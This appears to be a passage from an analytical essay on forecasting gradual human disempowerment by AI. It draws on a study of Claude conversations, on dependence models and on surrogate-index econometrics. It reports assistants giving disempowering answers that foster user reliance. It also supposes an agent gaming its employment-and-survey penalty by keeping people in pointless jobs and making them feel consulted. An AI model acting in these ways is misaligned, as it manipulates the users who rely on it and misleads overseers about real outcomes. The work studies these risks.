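| User adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | none found | 0 |

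These are the closest thing to outcome labels in the data, but they are badly incomplete. A user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most users who adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. An estimator trained on these labels would partly learn to predict which users come back to complain.

The rates also vary by topic, which shows how far this measure is from measuring power in society. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A programmer who understands what Claude is doing and is happy to let it write the code isn't disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense. But if millions of programmers do the same and employers stop needing them, they could lose much of their economic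 influence without any conversation looking harmful. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the harm they measured.

Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone before AI systems work independently. If those people routinely act on judgments that aren't their own, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it. The study doesn't test whether this happens.

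The rise in worrying conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 would also be a poor basis for a forecast. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, and it occurred even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of it. But the data come only from conversations that users chose to rate. As Claude improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple mistakes, which would make other problems look more common. Users may also have become more open about their difficulties. Signs of actual harm rose during the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

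The data can't supply the missing numbers in Oberman's model either. The researchers rated how dependent users seemed and found more potential for harm when dependence was greater. The dependence ratings could serve as a rough measure of ε, but the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't measure how ε grows or fades.

One of their experiments bears on Oberman's assumption that approval rewards dependence. They took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. Developers use such models in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Ordinary users had rated disempowering conversations more highly than average, so the incentive seems to exist in raw feedback but to be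 weak in at least one model used for training. Simulations with a strong incentive might therefore exaggerate how quickly assistants make users reliant on them.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Economists have long had to judge programmes before the final results are in. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, predict a long-term outcome Y, such as employment over nine years, from several short-term outcomes S, such as jobs and earnings in the first few quarters. They call the short-term outcomes surrogates. The index is the average long-term outcome for people with given surrogates and background characteristics X:

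$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x\right]$$

Researchers learn μ from older data in which they know how things turned out. Then they run a new experiment, wait only for the surrogates, and calculate

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(S_1,X) - \mu(S_0,X)\right]$$

where S₁ and S₀ are the surrogates with and without the programme. The index is very similar to a value function, since it gives the expected later outcome from an intermediate state. The whole method resembles a short rollout with a learned value at its end, except that the first stretch takes place in the real world and needs no simulator.

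The key assumption, surrogacy, is that among people with the same surrogates and background, the long-term outcome does not depend on whether they took part in the programme. This fails if the programme affects the outcome by a route the surrogates don't capture, or if a hidden factor influences both the surrogates and the outcome. The method also needs random or effectively random assignment, and comparability, which means that the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment.

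Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They treated Riverside County as the new experiment, with 4,405 participants and a control group of 1,040. The older data came from 13,725 people in three other places. The researchers hid the later Riverside results and tried to predict them.

| Estimated effect of the programme | Employment rate | Earnings per quarter |
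|---|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 points | $249 |
| Surrogate index after six quarters | 6.1 points | $239 |
| Simple average of the first six quarters | 11.7 points | $327 |
| Surrogate index after one quarter | 1.1 points | $42 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple average was almost twice as high as the true effect on employment. The index was close to the true effect after a year and a half. This is the best evidence here that people can estimate slow effects without waiting for them. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the same programme and reports that the index improved with more quarters and more kinds of measurement.

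The task was easier than forecasting influence, though, because the surrogates were early values of the same quantities the index had to predict. The outcome was also an average over all 36 quarters, so the first six made up a sixth of it.

Athey and colleagues could also test their assumptions on the GAIN data, because they had the nine-year results. They prove that the assumptions can't be tested without such results. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no clear violation of surrogacy but rejected comparability, though the estimate was still good. Without assuming surrogacy, the data were compatible with any effect on employment between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points, so in both cases even the direction of the effect was uncertain.

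### When good indicators stop meaning what they did

The index did much worse on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard index substantially underestimated the programme's effects on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Trainees earn less at first because they are in class instead of at work. In ordinary data, low earnings are often a sign of lower ability or weaker prospects, so the trainees' low early earnings reduce the index's estimate of the programme's long-term effects.

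AI could cause the opposite error. In data from before AI, good work is a sign of a skilled worker. In the delegation example, the person with a skill of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.32 with AI help. Someone working alone would need a skill of 0.43 to do that well. An index trained on the older data would therefore predict a slightly better future for this person, even though their skill is falling toward zero.

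The same thing could happen to a whole economy. Suppose older data show that each extra point of employment goes with 0.5 points more human influence ten years later, on some agreed scale. A new AI system raises employment by 4 points, so the index predicts a gain of 2. But employment gave workers influence partly because employers needed them. If employers could now easily replace them, each point might add only 0.1, for a gain of 0.4. This would violate comparability. If the system also took over decisions that people used to make, and this reduced human influence by 3 points in a way that employment figures don't reflect, surrogacy would fail too. The true effect would be a loss of 2.6 points.

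More indicators would help with the second problem. Researchers could measure who makes decisions, or whether an organisation can still operate without its AI systems. But the older data would need to include both these indicators and the later outcome, and nobody recorded how well companies could operate without AI before they adopted it.

An index may also fail once a system optimises for it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Similarly, an agent whose penalty depended on employment and survey answers might learn to keep people in pointless jobs and make them feel consulted. Athey and colleagues recommend combining several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, which makes gaming the index harder but still possible.

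Random assignment is also difficult. Researchers can give an AI system to some offices and not others, but they can't do the same with a national economy, and offices without the system may still have to compete with those that have it. The control group would then lose influence too, and the experiment wouldn't measure that part of the effect.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A similar library for AI would take a long time to build. A trial that began in 2027 with the same follow-up as GAIN would finish in 2036, and its results would describe the AI systems of 2027.

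### What each source could and couldn't confirm

| Source | What an estimator could learn | What it couldn't validate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-channel model | how reliance can build up over a long relationship | whether real people and assistants behave this way |
| Delegation model | how a small change in reliance can decide the long-run outcome | where the boundary is, or whether societies have one |
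| Claude conversations | how common some harmful patterns are, and in which topics | what happens to people afterwards, or to their influence |
| Surrogate index | how to turn a short trial into a long-term forecast | whether indicators from the past still predict influence |

A designer could combine these sources, for example by training a network on simulated histories and then adjusting it with data from real trials. Testing the network on more histories from the same simulator would show only that it had learned that simulator. A harder test would be whether it can predict losses in a second simulator that works differently. Success would still be weak evidence about real societies, since people invented both simulators. Failure would be more informative, because a network that can't predict losses in a second simulator is unlikely to predict them in a real society.

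Researchers could test an estimator more directly on smaller outcomes. Within a few years, they could check whether it had correctly predicted which companies could still do their own accounts, or which users would find it hard to stop following an assistant's advice. That would test its forecasts for people and organisations, but would not show how those losses add up across an economy or a government.
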